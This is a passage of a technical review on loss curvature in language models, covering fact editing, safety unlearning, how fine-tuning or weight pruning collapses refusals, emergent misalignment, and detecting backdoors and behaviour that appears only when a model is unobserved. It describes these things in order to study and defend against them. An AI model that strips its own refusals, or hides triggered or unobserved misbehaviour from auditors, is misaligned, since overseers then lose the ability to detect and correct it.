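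Bernstein and colleagues found a similarly mixed result in small transformers trained to infer a mathematical rule from examples in the prompt. The models eventually memorized the training rules. Deleting flat directions from one MLP improved their predictions for new rules, recovering about half of the performance they had lost since their best point in training. Deleting flat directions from the attention weights in the same layer only hurt performance.

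### Writing edits into flat directions

If a direction is flat for everything a model normally does, changing the weights along it should do little damage. Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, used this idea to teach models new facts. They compute K-FAC from text that represents the abilities they want to preserve. Then they fine-tune the model on the new facts, but remove the steep components from every update:

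Q′ = U_G[(U_GᵀQU_A) ⊙ (1 − M)]U_Aᵀ.

Q is the gradient for one weight matrix, and M marks the steep directions, as before. The mask is the reverse of the one Merullo and colleagues used. They deleted the part of the weights in the flat directions, while CrispEdit keeps the original weights and allows changes only in those directions.

A language model has rarely reached an exact minimum of its loss, so a flat direction could still have a slope. Ikram and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring changes with a Bregman divergence. With z₀ for the original outputs and z for the new ones, it is

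ℓ(z) − ℓ(z₀) − ∇ℓ(z₀)ᵀ(z − z₀).

The last term subtracts the loss's slope at the original outputs, so the residual term R vanishes, as it does for the behavioral loss.

The researchers first tested the K-FAC approximation on a small network that could classify handwritten digits. They trained it to classify clothing while protecting its ability to read digits. Projections based on the exact Hessian preserved that ability best, with the Gauss-Newton matrix close behind. K-FAC and EK-FAC did reasonably well. A method that protected only the main activation directions did worse, so the gradient side of K-FAC helped in this case.

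The larger test involved 3,000 factual edits to LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, using curvature computed from Wikipedia text. The table shows the results for one of three datasets, as percentages. Adam-NSCL and AlphaEdit both use activations to decide which directions to protect.

| Method | Edits answered correctly | General knowledge (MMLU) | Following instructions (IFEval) | Math problems (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
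| Original model | 2.1 | 69.5 | 69.3 | 73.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46.8 | 69.3 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| Adam-NSCL | 16.6 | 69.2 | 29.6 | 39.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 52.7 | 47.7 | 45.5 |
| CrispEdit | 80.5 | 69.5 | 67.9 | 76.0 |

CrispEdit preserved the abilities in the table far better than ordinary fine-tuning did. But its edits did not carry over fully to prompts without a question-answering context, where the success rate fell from 80.5% to 57.4%. Accuracy on another science test, ARC-Challenge, fell from 58.0% to 55.0%, though the gain in math offsets much of this loss in the average.

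### Safety unlearning

The first version of *CrispEdit* left safety applications to future work. The abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning adds safety-unlearning tasks, which remove harmful knowledge or behavior. It reports high success with an average capability loss below 1%. That average also covers ordinary factual edits, and it measures side effects, not how completely the model lost the harmful knowledge.

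McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, describe a related method, K-FADE, in more detail. It raises the loss on text the model should forget, with the update

θ ← θ + η(G + λI)⁻¹∇L_F.

L_F is the loss on the text to forget, G is the Gauss-Newton matrix for the text to retain, η sets the step size and λ is the damping. The inverse makes the update small in high-curvature directions and allows a large one in flat directions. Unlike CrispEdit, this method has no sharp cutoff between them.

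McKinney and colleagues tested K-FADE on WMDP, a set of questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful in building weapons. K-FADE suppressed the correct answers while maintaining the model's general knowledge and fluency. On text where the model's behavior was meant to stay the same, its outputs changed less than with earlier methods. Fine-tuning the model afterwards weakened the unlearning, but developers could often restore the effect by applying the stored update again.

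*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* achieved more durable unlearning with a different method. CIR finds the most common directions in activations and output gradients, much as K-FAC does, and removes them before calculating each update. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced post-attack accuracy on hazardous biology questions by 30 times as much as an earlier method, Circuit Breakers. Unlearning can therefore be durable when updates are restricted to uncommon directions, although K-FADE's results show that using curvature does not guarantee this.

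### Free to change, but not unused

The results for arithmetic seem to conflict. When Merullo and colleagues deleted flat directions, the model's accuracy on GSM8K fell by a third, but Ikram and colleagues changed weights along flat directions without lowering accuracy. The size of the changes may explain much of the difference. Suppose arithmetic uses a direction with curvature 1 on arithmetic problems and 0 on other text. If only 1% of the text involves arithmetic, the direction's average curvature is 0.01, so both methods treat it as flat. If the weights have a coefficient of 2 along this direction, deleting it raises the loss on arithmetic by ½ × 1 × 2² = 2. Moving the weights by 0.1 along it raises that loss by only 0.005.

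The experiments also used different models, texts and weight matrices, so arithmetic may have relied less on the weights that CrispEdit changed. Applying both methods to the same matrices and measuring the size of each change would distinguish these explanations.

Bernstein and colleagues use a linear model to show why flat directions can contain useful information. Each input has r informative features and d random ones, which act as a barcode identifying the example. Some of the n training labels are false, and the model uses the barcode to fit them. Deleting the barcode weights lowers the expected squared error on new examples by

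s · d/(n − r − d − 1),

where s is the total variance of the label noise. With n = 1,000, r = 10 and d = 500, the reduction is about 1.02s.

In a real network, researchers don't know in advance which features are barcodes and can only separate them by curvature. The barcode features in the model have variance 1. An informative feature blends into them if its variance is below 1 + √(d/(n − r)), or about 1.71 in this example. Deleting the flat directions then removes weak but useful features together with the memorized labels. If false labels are rare, this does more harm than good, and it is best to delete nothing.

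The same problem limits what CrispEdit's benchmark scores can show. Ikram and colleagues found that as few as 100 text samples were enough to preserve these scores, so the tested abilities probably depend on steep directions that even a small sample reveals. A rare skill might not appear in such a sample, and CrispEdit would treat the weights behind that skill as free to change. The five benchmarks cover broad abilities, so they could easily miss a loss of knowledge like the one Merullo and colleagues found for company CEOs.

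## Curvature measured on safety data

The curvature of refusals appears to be concentrated in fewer weight directions than that of ordinary question answering. In one experiment, it rose sharply in the last layer after fine-tuning on harmless data made the model refuse less. But these measurements used only about 100 examples per sample, and took labels from the data instead of the model's predictions. Similar wording among the refusals, and changes in how well the model predicts them, could explain much of the pattern.

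### Sparse safety weights

Researchers first used simpler scores than curvature to look for safety-critical weights. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, studied two Llama-2 chat models. They multiplied each weight by its gradient on a set of refusals and averaged the absolute value over examples. This score is a first-order estimate of how much the loss would change if the weight were removed. They then looked for weights that scored high on refusals but not on ordinary instructions.

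These weights made up less than 3% of the model. Without them, the smaller model complied with over 90% of harmful requests, up from none. Its average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights that scored highest on refusals, including those that other tasks also used, accuracy fell to about 35%. Removing weights was therefore selective for refusals only when they left the shared weights in place.

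The score of Wei and colleagues is closer to curvature than the term "first-order" suggests. The average square of a weight times its gradient equals the weight squared times its diagonal entry in the empirical Fisher. This is twice the saliency from Optimal Brain Damage, with the empirical Fisher in place of the Hessian. The score is at most the square root of that average, and equals the square root when the weight's gradient has the same magnitude on every example. Like any diagonal measure, the score cannot detect combinations of weights.

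Wei and colleagues tested whether freezing the high-scoring weights protects refusal during later fine-tuning, as it should if refusal depends only on those weights. They froze 48% of the weights and fine-tuned the model on harmless instructions. With 10 training examples, the model complied with 34% of harmful requests, compared with 53% without freezing. With 50 examples, it complied with 91% either way. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the frozen weights. Qi and colleagues later preserved more safety by freezing weights chosen with a different score, so the choice of score may also matter.

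Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, checked whether different refusals lead to the same weights. They applied the gradient score to ten datasets and divided the number of weights selected on all ten by the number selected on at least one. This ratio was between 0.28 and 0.46 across four models, and between 0.15 and 0.26 after they excluded weights that ordinary instructions also used. They concluded that current methods do not reliably find a stable safety region.

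However, their measure is strict. If 80% of each set is common to all ten and the other 20% is unique to that set, the measure is 0.8/(0.8 + 10 × 0.2) = 0.29. It can also equal 0.29 when only 31% of each set is common to all ten. The selected weights clearly depend on the dataset, but the part common to all ten sets could be small or large.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested directions instead of single weights. In five models, they took the difference between the weights before and after alignment training and found its largest directions. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on math problems or harmful answers, keeping only the part of each weight change that lay in those directions. Both math and harmful training were more effective with the alignment directions than with random ones.

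Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions strongly affect behavior in general and are not specific to safety. They chose the directions by how far training had moved the weights, so their experiment leaves open whether curvature measured on safety data would separate refusal better.

### Concentrated curvature on refusals

*When Safety Routing Breaks* measured that curvature directly. The researchers used 100 harmful requests with refusals written by GPT-4o and 100 science questions with correct answers. For every weight matrix in every layer, they computed the gradient of each response's log-probability and averaged the gradients' outer products. The result is the empirical Fisher, because the responses come from the data.

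The researchers then calculated how much of the curvature lay in the steepest directions, as a share of the total for the steepest 64. The table gives the results for a Llama model with 8 billion weights, before they gave it any extra safety training.

| Share of curvature | Refusals | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Steepest direction, average | 0.491 | 0.271 |
| Steepest five directions, average | 0.657 | 0.516 |
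| Steepest direction, second-to-last layer | 0.718 | 0.223 |
| Steepest direction, last layer | 0.431 | 0.185 |

The researchers infer that refusal depends on a small number of sensitive directions. The low rank alone is weak evidence for this, because 100 examples produce at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so any behavior would look low-rank in a sample this small. The difference between refusals and science answers needs explaining.

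Wording could produce that difference. Many refusals open with nearly the same apology, while answers to science questions vary. Similar targets tend to produce similar gradients. Suppose all 100 gradients have length one, and every pair has the same cosine similarity s (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones). The largest eigenvalue of their empirical Fisher is then s + (1 − s)/100, and each of the other 99 is (1 − s)/100.

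The steepest direction has a share of 0.49 when s = 0.375, about the value for refusals, and 0.27 when s = 0.18, about the value for science questions. To produce this difference, the refusal gradients would only have to be about twice as similar to one another as the science gradients. They could be that similar because the model has a common mechanism for refusing, or because the refusals begin with the same few words.

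The paper reports no control that separates these explanations. The researchers could have paired harmless questions with a single stock reply. If the curvature for those replies were equally concentrated, repeated wording would be enough to explain the result. They could also have used refusals with more varied wording and matched the two sets for length.

Another problem is that GPT-4o wrote the refusals. The Llama model may have assigned low probability to the phrasing of some refusals, which would give those refusals too much weight in the empirical Fisher.

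### Sharpness before and after fine-tuning

The researchers next trained the Llama model on about 10,000 refusals. Afterwards it complied with none of the harmful requests in a standard test, and the largest eigenvalue for refusals had fallen about a hundredfold in most layers. They then fine-tuned the model on 100 ordinary instructions, which raised its compliance with harmful requests to 59.6%.

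This second round of training further lowered the largest curvature eigenvalue for refusals in the middle layers but raised it 11.2-fold in the last layer, as measured in the matrix that writes each MLP's output to the residual stream. The researchers repeated the measurement on a copy of the model trained on science questions instead of refusals. The same second round raised that copy's last-layer curvature for science questions only 1.2-fold.

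They attribute this to a routing failure, in which the model still represents a request as harmful but its last layers no longer convert that information into a refusal. On this view, the last layer has become fragile because small weight changes there strongly affect refusal.

However, better prediction of the refusals could produce numbers of this size. For a choice between two tokens, the empirical Fisher is proportional to (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gives the token in the data. If training raises p from 0.9 to 0.99, this factor falls a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.0001. The true Fisher is proportional to p(1 − p), which falls only about ninefold, from 0.09 to 0.0099. The 100 test refusals came from the same collection as the safety training data, so the model had probably learned to predict them very well.

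The later rise could have the same cause. Lowering p from 0.99 to 0.967 is enough to multiply the empirical Fisher by 11.2. The fine-tuned model refused much less often, so its probability for the recorded refusals almost certainly fell. The loss of refusals may therefore have caused the higher sharpness, rather than the reverse. The science model's accuracy fell only from 90.9% to 77.4%, so its smaller rise is not surprising.

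Worse predictions alone would tend to raise curvature in every layer, though, and the middle layers became flatter, so something about the last layer probably did change. Researchers could measure that change more reliably by sampling labels from the model and using refusals from outside the training set.

The damage was also less specific to refusal than the science scores suggest. Accuracy on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, fell from 63.1% to 47.2% in the same Llama model. In a Qwen model with similar safety training, it fell from 73.7% to 68.7%, while compliance with harmful requests rose from zero to 67.5%.

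Two other training methods offer indirect evidence on whether sharpness causes the loss of refusal. Adaptive sharpness-aware minimization (ASAM) steers training toward flat regions of the loss. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small low-rank addition to each matrix. After training on 100 ordinary instructions, the Llama model complied with 59.6% of harmful requests under full fine-tuning, 42.1% under ASAM and 11.0% under LoRA. After 5,000 instructions, it complied with 67.6%, 49.4% and 31.2%, respectively.

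The researchers say both methods reduce sharpness in the last layers. But LoRA also limits how the weights can move, which could protect refusal regardless of curvature. ASAM, which targets flatness directly, protected refusal less than LoRA did.

### Swapping activations between models

As a cross-check, the researchers used activation patching, which replaces an internal activation in one model with the corresponding activation from another. They ran the safety-trained model and its fine-tuned version on the same harmful requests and compared their refusal margins at the position where the answer begins. The refusal margin is the highest logit among a list of refusal words minus the highest among a list of compliance words. Copying the residual stream after the last layer from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the margin lost in fine-tuning.

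Restoring 96.9% of the margin doesn't show that the last layer controls refusal, though *When Safety Routing Breaks* presents it as causal evidence that it does. After the last layer, the model only normalizes the residual stream and multiplies it by the matrix that produces the logits, so the copied vector contains nearly everything that determines the first token of the answer. The patch would therefore restore nearly the whole margin whichever layers the fine-tuning had changed.

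The results for earlier layers are more informative. Copying the residual stream at an earlier layer restored less of the margin, which suggests that later layers contributed to the loss of refusal. But those layers also read from other token positions, where the researchers had kept the fine-tuned model's activations. A more direct test would swap only the weights of the last MLP between the two models. If the fine-tuned model then refused again, the change in those weights would have caused the loss of refusal.

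Two results give better support to the claim that the fine-tuned model retains information about refusal. When the researchers applied the model's final output step to the residual stream at each layer (the logit lens), refusal words still gained strength through the later layers, but compliance words gained more. Training on just 10 safety examples also brought compliance with harmful requests back to zero.

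Starting every answer with an apology such as "I'm sorry" reduced compliance from 59.6% to 2.1% without any change to the weights. This is weaker evidence, because almost any language model tends to continue an apology with a refusal.

### How fine-tuning could drift into sensitive directions

If refusal depends on a few steep directions, it is unclear why harmless training should move the weights along them. If 100 directions matter in a model with 7 billion weights, a random change to the weights would have only about one part in 70 million of its squared length in those directions. One explanation is that some harmless examples have gradients that conflict with refusal. But *When Safety Routing Breaks* trained Llama models on the 100 examples with the least conflict, and the models still complied with more than half of the harmful requests.

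Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, propose that the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path of training toward the sensitive directions. Let F be the Fisher matrix for safety data, and P the projection onto its d steepest directions. Let g and H be the gradient and Hessian of the fine-tuning loss at the original weights θ*. Their theory requires three conditions:

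1. Almost all of the curvature in F lies in the d steepest directions, and each of these has a curvature of at least λ.
2. Training starts almost at right angles to these directions: ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε, where ε is small.
3. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss pushes the weights toward them: ‖F^½PHg‖ ≥ γ, where γ is positive.

They treat training as continuous movement down the gradient. After a short time t, the weights have changed by

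θ(t) − θ* = −tg + ½t²Hg + terms of order t³.

By the second condition, the first term almost avoids the sensitive directions. By the third, the next term enters them. The resulting theorem gives a lower bound on the drift, weighted by curvature:

‖F^½P(θ(t) − θ*)‖ ≥ ½γt² − cεt − terms of order t³,

where c is the square root of the largest curvature in F.

For example, a model might have two weights, a and b, both starting at zero. Its refusal loss is ½b², so only b affects refusal. Its fine-tuning loss is −a − ab. The starting gradient is (−1, 0), so training at first moves only a. But once a is positive, raising b also lowers the fine-tuning loss, so b starts to grow. After a short training time t, a is about t and b is about ½t². The refusal loss is then about t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies it by about 16.

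Springer and colleagues claim that this fourth-power growth follows whenever the three conditions hold, and they use it to explain why refusals can collapse suddenly. Their proof does not establish the claim, because its lower bound on the safety loss is half the squared drift minus an error of order t³. For small t, t³ is larger than t⁴, so the error can cancel the fourth-power term.

Drift into a direction that was sensitive at the start need not damage refusal if other weight changes compensate. Suppose the refusal loss in the example is instead ½(b − ½a²)². At the starting point, the curvature is still 0 along a and 1 along b, so all three conditions still hold, and b drifts exactly as before. But the refusal loss is now zero along the curve b = ½a², which the training path follows closely. At t = 0.1, the Fisher matrix predicts a refusal loss of 0.0000125, while the true loss is less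 than a ten-billionth.

The drift theorem still describes a plausible mechanism, but its relevance depends on whether real models meet the third condition. Springer and colleagues did not measure this, and describe the necessary second-order analysis as computationally prohibitive. However, the condition uses the Hessian only through the product Hg, which takes about as much computation as a few gradients. Researchers could project that product onto estimated safety directions to test the condition in language models.

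### Overlap scores and emergent misalignment

Springer and colleagues tested the simpler prediction that fine-tuning does more harm when its weight changes overlap with sensitive directions. They computed gradients on 100 safe answers, compressed the gradients for each matrix to 4,096 numbers with a random projection, and formed the Fisher matrix F from these. Its eigenvalues fell steeply in every layer, but this spectrum is also limited to 100 nonzero eigenvalues, and the paper gives no spectrum for ordinary text for comparison.

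They then fine-tuned two models on seven datasets. For each matrix, they compressed the weight change to a vector Δ in the same way and calculated an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ. Another language model rated the answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (least harmful) to 5. The table gives the average ratings.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3 1.7B, full | Qwen3 1.7B, LoRA | Llama 3.2 3B, full | Llama 3.2 3B, LoRA |
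|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Random instructions | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| Math problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Instructions selected to erode safety | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

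With full fine-tuning, the two kinds of bad advice produced overlap scores similar to those for harmful answers, and the first three datasets produced much lower scores. But the scores for the instructions selected to erode safety did not stand out clearly from those for the harmless datasets. With LoRA, the scores showed no clear relationship to harmfulness. LoRA training on summaries or math left the Llama model's rating essentially unchanged, which contradicts the paper's claim that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful.

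The overlap score depends on the size of a weight change as well as its direction. Doubling a change quadruples its score, so a dataset could score highly just by moving the weights further. Dividing the score by the squared length of the change would remove this effect, and length alone would make a useful baseline, but Springer and colleagues report neither. Computing the score also requires fine-tuning the model, so developers could use it to check a finished model for problems but cannot use it to screen a dataset before training.

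The financial and medical datasets come from research on emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad behavior makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. The overlap scores therefore give some evidence, based on curvature, about the training that causes this effect. They do not show which directions carry the broader misbehavior, because the ratings measured only responses to openly harmful requests.

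In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for other solutions to the same narrow task. No run had clearly better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. Activations from before the narrow fine-tuning helped predict how aligned the model's answers would be afterwards. These results do not show how steep or flat the loss is around the solutions they found, so curvature measurements could add to them.

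### "Fisher weights" without gradients

Some safety research uses curvature terms for quantities that involve no curvature. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) studied guard models, which screen requests for other AI systems. To preserve safety during fine-tuning, they penalized changes in activations along 32 directions per layer, chosen mainly to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. They describe the weights in this penalty as "curvature-aware" and derived from Fisher information.

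For a direction u and an activation vector h, however, their formula for the weight is

E[(u·h)²].

This is the mean squared activation along u, which equals uᵀAu, where A is K-FAC's activation matrix. The formula contains no gradient, loss or label. A Fisher weight would replace h with the gradient of the log-probability with respect to h, and so would measure how strongly the prediction changes along u.

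The formula and the Fisher information can rank directions in opposite orders. Suppose the activation along one direction is always 10 but doesn't affect the output, while the activation along another is either 1 or −1 and determines the verdict. The formula gives the first direction a weight of 100 and the second a weight of 1, although the Fisher information along the first is zero. The penalty squares these weights, so it would penalize changes along the first direction 10,000 times as strongly as changes along the second.

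The paper also reports a different quantity, the "Fisher score". This score divides the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts by the spread within each group, so it doesn't measure curvature either.

The penalty may still be useful. Granite Guardian, a guard model, refused 17 of 20 harmful prompts before fine-tuning on 2,000 ordinary instructions and none afterward. When fine-tuned with the penalty, it refused 15. In a larger test of another guard model, WildGuard, attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time before fine-tuning, 17.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.6% after fine-tuning with the penalty.

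But Hossain and colleagues do not report how the penalty performs with equal weights, although they promise ablations of each component, so the improvement could come entirely from holding activations in place. Granite Guardian's collapse may not be specific to safety, because every answer it gave after ordinary fine-tuning was ambiguous, and its average activations for harmful and harmless prompts became identical.

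### Backdoors, deception and sycophancy

Neither *When Safety Routing Breaks* nor Springer and colleagues measured curvature on backdoors (hidden behaviors that a particular trigger activates), deception or sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy). Their results for refusal may not apply to these behaviors. Researchers can write a plausible refusal for almost any harmful request, but a sentence that is deceptive in one context can be honest in another. The curvature of that sentence's log-probability would mostly reflect how the model produces the sentence, whether or not it is deceptive.

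Matched prompts would reduce this problem. For sycophancy, researchers could ask the same factual questions with and without a user's mistaken opinion, compute a true Fisher matrix for each set, and look for directions with high curvature only when the opinion is present. For backdoors, they could compare prompts with and without the trigger. Kane and colleagues built models to misbehave only when nobody would review the output. These models would suit this test because the researchers know which instructions bring out the behavior. They could then remove the candidate directions and check whether the hidden behavior disappears while the model's other answers stay the same.

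## Why averaging hides rare behaviors, and methods that avoid it

A weight direction that is essential to a rare behavior can look almost flat when researchers average curvature over ordinary text. If the sample contains no example of the behavior, the direction may not show up at all. Researchers who have examples of the behavior can avoid this problem by measuring curvature on them. Otherwise, they can try to split a model's gradients or weights into parts that each matter on only a few inputs. So far, researchers have applied these splitting methods only to small models or single matrices of larger ones.

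### How averaging dilutes curvature

Suppose a behavior is active on a share p of tokens, and on those tokens the loss has curvature c along a direction that nothing else uses. The average curvature along that direction is then pc. With c = 50 and p = 0.0001, this is 0.005, so a direction with curvature 1 on every token has 200 times the average curvature. The two averages would be equal only if the behavior were active on 2% of tokens.

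K-FAC can widen the gap because its estimate for a rare kind of input can shrink in proportion to p² instead of p, which would give 0.0000005 here.

Bernstein and colleagues use a measure called the participation ratio that can reveal this kind of dilution. If example i contributes curvature cᵢ to a direction, the ratio over n examples is

(Σcᵢ)² / (nΣcᵢ²).

A direction with an average curvature of 0.005 has a ratio of 1 if its curvature is the same on every token, but a ratio of 0.0001 if its curvature is 50 on one token in 10,000 and zero on the rest. In the first layer of an image classifier that had memorized some noise images, the ratio was about a tenth as large for the flattest directions as for the steepest. Researchers could use the ratio to find directions that look flat on average but matter greatly on a few inputs, but only if their sample includes those inputs.

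Suppose a trigger occurs once in 100 million tokens. A sample of 20 million tokens, the size Merullo and colleagues used to separate memorized text from general skills, would contain 0.2 occurrences on average, with an 82% chance of containing none. A 95% chance of at least one occurrence would require about 300 million tokens. Even then, one occurrence with curvature 50 would add less than 0.0000002 to the average curvature. If an attacker chooses a trigger that never appears in ordinary text, no sample of ordinary text will contain it.

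A behavior's contribution to average curvature depends only on how often the behavior occurs and how sharply the loss curves when it does, not on how much harm it could do. Low average curvature is therefore no evidence that a model lacks a hidden trigger or a goal it acts on only in unusual circumstances, such as when it has evidence that nobody will review its output.

Even after averaging, the loss may still curve steeply along some of the weights that produce a rare behavior. For example, a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code can reuse the weights the model needs for all code. Averaging is most likely to hide the weights that connect the trigger to the insecure code.

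### Contrasting two sets of examples

Computing curvature only on examples of a behavior, as studies of refusal do, raises p to 1. A mixed sample also helps. If one token in ten involves the behavior, the direction in the example above has an average curvature of 5 and outranks the shared direction. But researchers have to know which examples to collect. An auditor who suspects that a model sometimes writes insecure code could measure curvature on insecure code without knowing what triggers it, but the model may use different weights to predict that code when the trigger is absent.

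Directions that all text depends on, such as those for grammar, are also steep on examples of the behavior. To filter them out, researchers can compute one Fisher matrix F_B on the behavior and another, F_R, on reference text. They then look for the direction v that maximizes

vᵀF_B v / vᵀ(F_R + κI)v,

where κ is a small damping constant. Setting the derivative to zero gives a generalized eigenvalue problem,

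F_B v = γ(F_R + κI)v,

in which each eigenvalue γ equals the ratio along its direction. The table shows why the ratio and the damping both matter, using three directions that are eigenvectors of both matrices.

| Direction | Curvature on behavior | Curvature on reference text | Difference | Ratio, κ = 0 | Ratio, κ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 120 | 100 | 20 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Behavior | 5 | 0.01 | 4.99 | 500 | 45 |
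| Noise | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.01 |

Subtracting the matrices would put grammar first, and the undamped ratio would put noise first. Only the damped ratio ranks the behavior's direction highest.

*Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) solves this problem to find fine-tuning directions that help most with a new task for a given risk of forgetting old ones. *CBD* (2026), an unlearning method, compares text the model should forget with text it should retain. It damps the matrix for the retained text because a finite sample leaves many directions with no measured curvature. Both methods use the resulting directions to choose weight updates, so they offer only indirect evidence that contrast can locate a behavior.

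Two properties make the approach attractive for that purpose. First, rescaling the weights in different layers changes both matrices in the same way, so the ratios stay the same without damping. This removes the scaling problem that makes raw curvature hard to compare across layers. Second, K-FAC splits the problem into two small ones, A_B v = μA_R v for activations and G_B u = λG_R u for gradients, and the ratio along uvᵀ is λμ. Damping weakens the invariance to rescaling, and it prevents the split unless researchers damp the small matrices separately.

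The result also depends on how well the two sets match. If the behavior examples are longer or more formal than the reference text, the leading directions may reflect length or tone.

### Splitting gradients example by example

Averaging discards the information about which inputs use which directions. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, keep the examples separate. They look for a set of weight directions from which a few are enough to rebuild the gradient of any one example. Their method, L3D, repeats these steps on batches of data:

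1. Pair each example with another one at random, and use the model's output on the second as a fixed reference.
2. Compute the gradient, with respect to the weights, of the difference between the first example's output and the reference. For language models, the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
3. Multiply this gradient by a matrix V_in to get one number for each candidate direction.
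4. Keep the largest 10% of these numbers across the batch and set the others to zero.
5. Multiply the result by a second matrix, V_out, whose columns are the candidate directions. This gives a rebuilt gradient.
6. Adjust both matrices to reduce the distance between the original and rebuilt gradients, relative to the size of the original.

Chrisman and colleagues also considered using a uniform output or the average output as the reference. All three seemed to work on toy networks, but they judged a random example to be the least biased. To save memory, they restrict each direction to a low-rank form.

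The first tests of L3D used toy networks whose correct parts were known. One network compressed five input features into two hidden units, and L3D found one direction for each feature, with a reconstruction error of 19%. The error was 6.4% for a network that computed linear combinations of ten inputs, and 32% for a deeper one that squared each of five inputs. The 10% limit explains part of the last error, because it allowed each example only half a direction on average. Moving the weights along one direction mainly changed the output that depended on it, though larger moves began to affect other outputs.

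Chrisman and colleagues also split one attention block of a language model with 8 million weights into 100 directions. Many of these directions had a recognizable role, such as completing "Thank" with "you", but the reconstruction error was 40%. When they split one block of an image classifier, the error was 23%, and 40% of the directions went unused.

These results do not yet extend to rare behaviors. With the 10% limit, the average direction helps rebuild 10% of the gradients, and even the least used of the ten directions the paper highlights helped rebuild 2.3%. A behavior that appears in one example in 10,000 would compete for a place with directions used a thousand times as often. L3D also relies on gradients, so it describes small weight changes and may not predict the effect of deleting a direction.

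Chrisman and colleagues suggest targeting a chosen behavior by either replacing the random pairs with pairs selected to isolate it or comparing the outputs of two models on the same input. The second option would suit a fine-tuned model that might have acquired a backdoor, though the inputs would still have to include the trigger.

### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition splits the weights instead of the gradients. In attribution-based parameter decomposition, Braun and colleagues write a network's weights as a sum of components, each as large as the whole network. They train the components with three losses. The first penalizes differences between the sum of the components and the original weights. For the second, they use gradients to estimate which components matter most on each input, add up only those, and penalize differences between the resulting network's output and the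 original output. The third favors components that are low-rank and span few layers.

For a toy network that stored 40 features in 10 dimensions, the components pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were about 6% too small. The method also handled a network that computed 100 functions with 50 neurons, even when the neurons were spread over two layers, although more of the components mixed two functions in that case.

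The method is hard to scale. Storing 10,000 components for a model with 67 million weights would take 2.7 terabytes at four bytes per number. It also works only if researchers choose nearly the right number of active components in advance. Gradients are often a poor estimate of the effect of removing a component.

Stochastic parameter decomposition addresses these problems. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each weight matrix as a sum of components uvᵀ, which take far less memory. A small trained network predicts the importance g of each component on each input, from 0 to 1. During training, the method multiplies the component by

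m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g = 1, the component stays intact. If g = 0, the method may remove any fraction of it. One loss requires the output to stay the same under these random removals, while another pushes the importance values toward zero.

Removing a random amount of each component helps detect components that cancel each other out. If one component adds 1 to an output and another subtracts 1, removing both changes nothing, so both would seem unimportant in a test that always removed them together. Removing different amounts of each changes the output, which shows that they have an effect.

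The new method recovered the toy networks' directions almost perfectly, with sizes within about 3% of the correct values, and succeeded on two networks where the attribution-based method had failed. One matrix that the earlier method had split into 100 parts now appeared to be a single part of rank 50. The researchers blame the earlier result on a poor choice of the number of active components. Each component now lies within a single matrix, so grouping components that work together across layers still requires a further step.

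### Larger models and hidden behaviors

In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues made the test stricter by not only trying random removals but also searching for the ones that damage the output most. They decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices of their 67-million-weight model. About 10,000 components remained in use, and an average of 205 of them mattered at each token position.

The match to the original model was imperfect. Under random removals, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84, a level the original model had reached after 27% of its training. With only the components of nonzero importance, the loss rose to 2.94, which the original had reached after 12%. A 20-step search for damaging removals produced a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.83 from the original outputs, but a 160-step search raised it to 25, so the components are much less separable than the random tests suggest.

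Cao and colleagues reached larger models by training components to reproduce the output of their own matrix instead of the whole model's. They also tied each component to a feature in the model's activations. The table shows how far each approach had scaled by late 2026.

| Method | Largest model | Part decomposed |
|---|---|---|
| L3D | 8-million-weight language model | One attention block |
| Attribution-based | Toy networks | Selected weight matrices |
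| Stochastic | GPT-2 small, 124 million weights | One layer |
| Adversarial | 67-million-weight language model | All attention and MLP matrices |
| Activation-supported (Cao and colleagues) | Qwen-3-8B, 8 billion weights | One attention matrix |

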